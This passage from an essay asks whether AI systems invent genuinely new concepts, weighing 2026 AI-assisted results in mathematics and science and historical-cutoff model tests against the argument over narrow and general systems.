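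The questions should also include cases in which the old theory survived. By the late 1920s, physicists knew that electrons from some radioactive nuclei carried away less energy than the nuclei had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy. In December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested in a private letter that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy, and he was right. A model that had only learned to say that classical physics is wrong would give Bohr's answer. Talkie would suit this question well because its text ends in the same month as Pauli's letter.

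Numbers are harder to fake than phrases. General relativity predicts that light passing the edge of the Sun bends by

4*GM*/(*c*²*R*) ≈ 1.75 seconds of arc

where *G* is the constant in Newton's law of gravity, *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius, and a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree. The equivalence principle alone gives half of this, the value in Einstein's paper of 1911. The German astronomer Johann von Soldner had got nearly the same half value from Newton's theory in 1801. A model trained up to 1911 could find the half value in its library, but only curved space gives the whole of it. If the model derived the full value from its own principles, and other questions turned up no sign of leakage, that would be very strong evidence.

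The test could also examine judgement separately from invention. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on historical text were the best at assigning high probability to what people of the time had written, but that commercial models were better at writing answers themselves. The same method could measure whether a model trained only on text up to 1904 assigns a higher probability to Einstein's two principles than to rival proposals written in the same style. The model might fail to invent relativity but still recognise it as promising. Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks this ability to recognise promising ideas.

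### General and narrow systems in these tests

Every historical-cutoff model described here is a general system, although some are small. Talkie's training data includes newspapers, patents and court cases as well as physics. If Talkie or a successor rediscovered general relativity, Wolf's doubts about language models would look much weaker, but the case for narrow systems would be no stronger. To get evidence about narrow systems, researchers could train one model only on the physics of the period and another of the same size on all the period's text. Hla's work with extra physics texts doesn't provide this comparison, because he added them to a model already trained on a wide range of subjects.

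*Unsatz* compares general systems with narrow ones. Of the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT 6 Astra solved 39 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31, while conventional equation-finding methods and neural networks fitted to the data solved 14 between them. The general systems clearly did better, but the narrow methods tested do much less than a narrow system could if it also planned its work and revised its theories.

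*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) took the astronomy literature up to several past dates and looked for questions that astronomers would later take up. Simply prompting a language model did not find them reliably. A more specialised program, which used no language model and searched the literature for conflicting claims and untested assumptions, found such questions at every date. It had no training from which it could have learned of later discoveries, so this result is less exposed to leakage than any from a modern language model.

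## New concepts in the AI results of 2026, and whether they took a general system

A model that rediscovers an old idea may have read about it, and models whose training data was restricted enough to rule this out are weak. Open problems avoid both difficulties, because nobody knows the answers beforehand and the strongest systems can try them. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics. A proof has to include every definition it uses, so mathematicians can check whether any are new.

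### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid, each point has four neighbours at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows eight slanting steps as well as the four straight ones. At distance 65, which is 5 × 13, it has 36, and further primes of the right kind add more. If the grid is then shrunk so that the popular distance becomes one unit, the number of pairs is about

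*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent sinks slowly towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and in May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof and the reactions of nine mathematicians. Each point of Erdős's grid can be written as a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system made by adding solutions of an equation to the ordinary fractions. The field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, which is two in this case. The model kept the parts of Erdős's construction but changed which of them grow:

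| | Erdős's grid | The model's construction |
|---|---|---|
| Number field | Fixed, of degree 2 | Degree grows without limit |
| Primes used | More and more | A fixed set |
| Size of the region | Grows | Fixed |

A field of high degree gives a grid in many dimensions. Each point in the grid has many coordinates, each of which is a position in a plane, so keeping only one coordinate flattens the grid onto a plane. The model looked for steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, because these still have length 1 after flattening. There are enough of these steps to keep the exponent above 1 by a constant margin, which is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the shortened proof.

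Number theorists already knew how to build endless towers of suitable fields, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, called the new construction a natural though difficult generalisation of the old one, and noted that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar was more impressed, and wrote of Erdős's construction that the new one "changes this paradigm quite a bit".

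Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the experiment on planetary orbits, considered the result a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thought the model had introduced some small new abstractions and had not found the answer by simple brute force. But he thought it had still combined ideas from the mathematical literature, and had not made a leap like Einstein's.

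Mathematicians had missed the construction partly because the obvious first attempt is misleading. Will Sawin explained that picking any other field, keeping it fixed and letting the region grow gives exactly Erdős's result again. Nothing in that calculation suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found the idea too daunting to pursue.

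Timothy Gowers suggested a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert needs a hint of *k* bits (yes-or-no choices) and then takes time *t* to rebuild the proof. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible one, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*

A 10-bit hint means about a thousand attempts, and a 40-bit hint about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, Gowers's hints amount to these:

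1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise Erdős's grid.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

The first part of the hint is a single bit, though it conveys more information than that because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers concluded that the whole hint is probably short. He suspected that a longer one would be needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof about a related Erdős problem, which brought several surprising ideas into geometry. He had at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture, which would have seemed to require a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample.

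On Thagard's scale of conceptual change, the May result is a mild addition. It refutes a rule and adds a new kind of point set to geometry, but leaves the concepts of point, distance and number field unchanged. Mathematicians have begun to use the addition, though. Within days, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved another long-standing conjecture and cited the remarks on the first disproof. By July the construction apparently had a name, since another paper citing OpenAI's result is titled *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026).

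### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the language model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

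The map sends (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so no other map can undo it. Anyone can check this with a little arithmetic, but the formulas were hard to find. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel, while formulas of this size have only a few hundred adjustable coefficients. He thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

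Terence Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to the cubic determines how each of them must have changed, so the multiplication can be undone locally. Tao then restricts the pairs to a three-dimensional set that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this equivalence by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

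All of these ideas are old, including the resultant, the standard test for whether two polynomials share a root. The counterexample is a new instance that refutes a rule, which puts it at the bottom of Thagard's scale. Explaining the remaining coincidence might still require a new concept, as explaining Balmer's formula for the light from hydrogen did, but so far the explanations have come from people.

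### The Riemann hypothesis and the permanent

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes below *x* stays within roughly √*x* of a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It extends a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of that. The new proof imitates it with theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested chaining together about √*X* of them for a sum with *X* terms, far more than a specialist would think of using. In the May result, too, the model had let a quantity grow that people had kept small.

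Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He recalls Tao saying in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If Zador is right, the proof supplied only the connection. But he is not a mathematician, and it is very early to judge. The proof is about 17 million lines long and was written for a computer to check. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it is a working draft and still relies on 13 numbered hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

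Counting definitions won't show whether the proof introduced useful new concepts. According to Rubinstein's checks, the proof depends on 1,484,729 declarations, but these include definitions and theorems from the checker's existing library as well as new ones. Some of the new definitions may be just abbreviations, and others may be as useful as "good" was in the proof about the ladder. Mathematicians will find out which are useful by trying to use them elsewhere. For now, the proof belongs no higher than the middle of Thagard's scale.

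The other November result concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a table with 20 rows, both have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant quickly, and the statement VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Scott Aaronson records in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. A theorem's importance doesn't show whether its proof needed new concepts, since the unit distance problem was also important but was solved with known tools. Two proofs on one day might mean that the ingredients were already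 in the literature, or only that one company hurried to match the other. There is not yet enough evidence to place this result on the scale.

People had already stated all four problems as conjectures in existing terms, so they are a poor test of whether AI can pose a new kind of question. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems Erdős posed. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, wrote in May that many people in his own field, arithmetic geometry, work on long programmes of theory instead of single problems, and that AI had so far had little effect there. He didn't expect this to last, and Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions too. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares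 the November proof to AlphaGo's move 37 as high praise, but Wolf had discounted that move because it answered somebody else's question.

### A candidate from biology

The examples from empirical science are all less clear than these proofs. One of the better candidates for a new idea from an AI system concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. In 2025 José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist why one family of these pieces turned up in so many species. The system uses several copies of a language model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. After two days, its top suggestion was that the pieces use tails from many different viruses, which let them into different bacteria. The group had already reached the same answer in experiments it had not yet published.

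The suggestion was useful and correct, but it used only existing concepts. Penadés's group had already named the family of DNA pieces and reported in 2023 that these pieces take tails from viruses. The system added a rule about which tails the pieces could use, which ranks near the bottom of Thagard's scale.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research on AI and graded the work against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

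Most scientists reuse ideas most of the time, so the models' doing so is not a serious fault in itself. Their reliance on first attempts may be more significant. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, because a wrong proof contains an error that the model or a checker can find. Epoch AI's tasks had no such test of whether an idea was good. The models may therefore look more inventive in mathematics because bad ideas are easier to reject there.

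### Darwin reads Malthus

If AI systems do start to invent larger concepts, the original argument implies that only general ones will. The best historical support for this is scientists' borrowing from other fields. In the autumn of 1838 Charles Darwin, who already had notebooks full of facts about variation and breeding, read Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Malthus argued that an unchecked human population can double every 25 years, while the food supply cannot keep up. This led Darwin to see that if far more animals and plants are born than can survive, those with helpful differences will tend to survive and pass them on. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently 20 years later, also credited Malthus.

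King argues the opposite, that scientific problems are restricted in scope, so an AI system mainly needs to understand the direct context of its problem and can do without comprehensive knowledge of vegetables and politics. Darwin is an awkward example for King, because he took an idea from political economy and also raised 233 cabbage seedlings to see how readily varieties cross. But all he needed from political economy was one well-known book, by Malthus, who had himself drawn on facts about plants and animals. A biology program with that book in its library would have had the same material, though nobody in 1837 could have said which book to include.

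But a program can have a wide library without being a general system. King describes how Don Swanson, in 1986, connected two sets of medical papers that did not refer to each other. Some papers showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their circulation in the cold. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. His method was to find a term that two separate literatures share. A program that did only this could cover every field of science and still be narrow, because it would perform one kind of task. It would suggest links between existing concepts, but would not work out from them what Darwin worked out from his.

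### What the proofs say about breadth

The 2026 proofs also support the argument for breadth. OpenAI states that the disproof in May came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and the Claude models behind the Jacobian and Riemann results are general too. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that language models suit interdisciplinary work because they learn from all disciplines at once, but says they have yet to demonstrate large-scale interdisciplinary discovery.

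But everything the model is known to have borrowed in May came from other parts of mathematics, such as the number theory it needed for a problem in geometry. A system trained on all of mathematics, and only on mathematics, would have had access to the same ideas, and would still count as narrow because it would work in one field. General training may have helped in less visible ways, by improving the model's reasoning or persistence. To find out, someone would have to train a mathematics-only model with similar resources and give it the same problems. The proofs show that general systems can do this work, but they leave open whether specialised systems could do it too.

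Melanie Matchett Wood, who also commented on the May result, suggested a group of specialists as another substitute for breadth. She believed that the mathematicians who checked the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. Between them they had the necessary knowledge, but nobody had a reason to assemble that group for that problem. Bloom similarly said that a successful mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, trust that other number fields were worth exploring and know the relevant theory well. Several people met some of these conditions, but one person was unlikely to meet them all. A single general system removes the need to guess which specialists a problem requires.

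Specialised programs can form concepts without this kind of help when everything they need lies within one field. BACON, AI-Newton and AlphaZero all did so, though their concepts are small additions. King's robot scientist Adam discovered new facts about yeast by running experiments, but it expressed its hypotheses in logic, using background knowledge that people had encoded. Small conceptual changes therefore don't require knowledge of many fields, and no AI, specialised or general, has yet made a large one.

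The line between narrow and general systems is also less clear in practice than in the argument. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička 2026) describes "AI scientists" made up of several specialised agents that divide the work and criticise each other. These agents usually run on general language models, even though they may look like narrow tools, so giving them specialised roles would do little to avoid the dangers of general systems.

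### Proposing, recognising and adopting a concept

The need for breadth varies with the stage of a concept's development. Proposing a concept requires breadth only when the material for it lies in another field, and then access to that field may be enough. The program BACON proposed specific heat using only its own table of data. The idea of natural selection drew on both biology and Malthus's work on population.

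Recognising a concept's worth depends more on working across fields. Within one field, a program can score a concept by how much it shortens the laws or improves the predictions, as AI-Newton does, but that score leaves out the concept's possible uses in other fields. Planck's energy element owed much of its importance to Einstein's use of it outside radiation, so a program that worked only on radiation could have proposed the element without ever identifying it as important.

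The May proof gives some evidence of how a general system handles this stage. The record of the model's reasoning includes the remark that the enormous degree of some number fields might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". According to Shankar, the model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked on that methodically. It could therefore tell a promising idea from the others, although Shalyt and colleagues had thought this was AI's main weakness. But the model was working on a famous conjecture, and Epoch AI's results suggest that models are much worse at picking out promising ideas when nobody has said what would count as success.

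The adoption of these ideas has so far depended on people. The nine mathematicians made the May proof shorter and easier to follow. The model had used a carefully chosen set of primes, and Sawin noticed that one prime would do. Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, which a newcomer would need in order to understand how the idea fits in. The Jacobian counterexample became useful to more mathematicians after Tao and others explained it.

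In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote it up. He thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. His second-best theorem is easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, so most of its value lies in the preliminaries. A field that rewards only theorems will tend to overlook the concepts in such preliminaries, whether a person or an AI proposes them.

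People could adopt the concepts that a narrow system invents, since the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples alone. It would be harder for people to recognise that a concept applies in another field, because they would first have to know that it exists, and a concept inside a specialised network may have no name. Schut and colleagues did find such concepts in AlphaZero, but they were looking for ideas that would help with chess.
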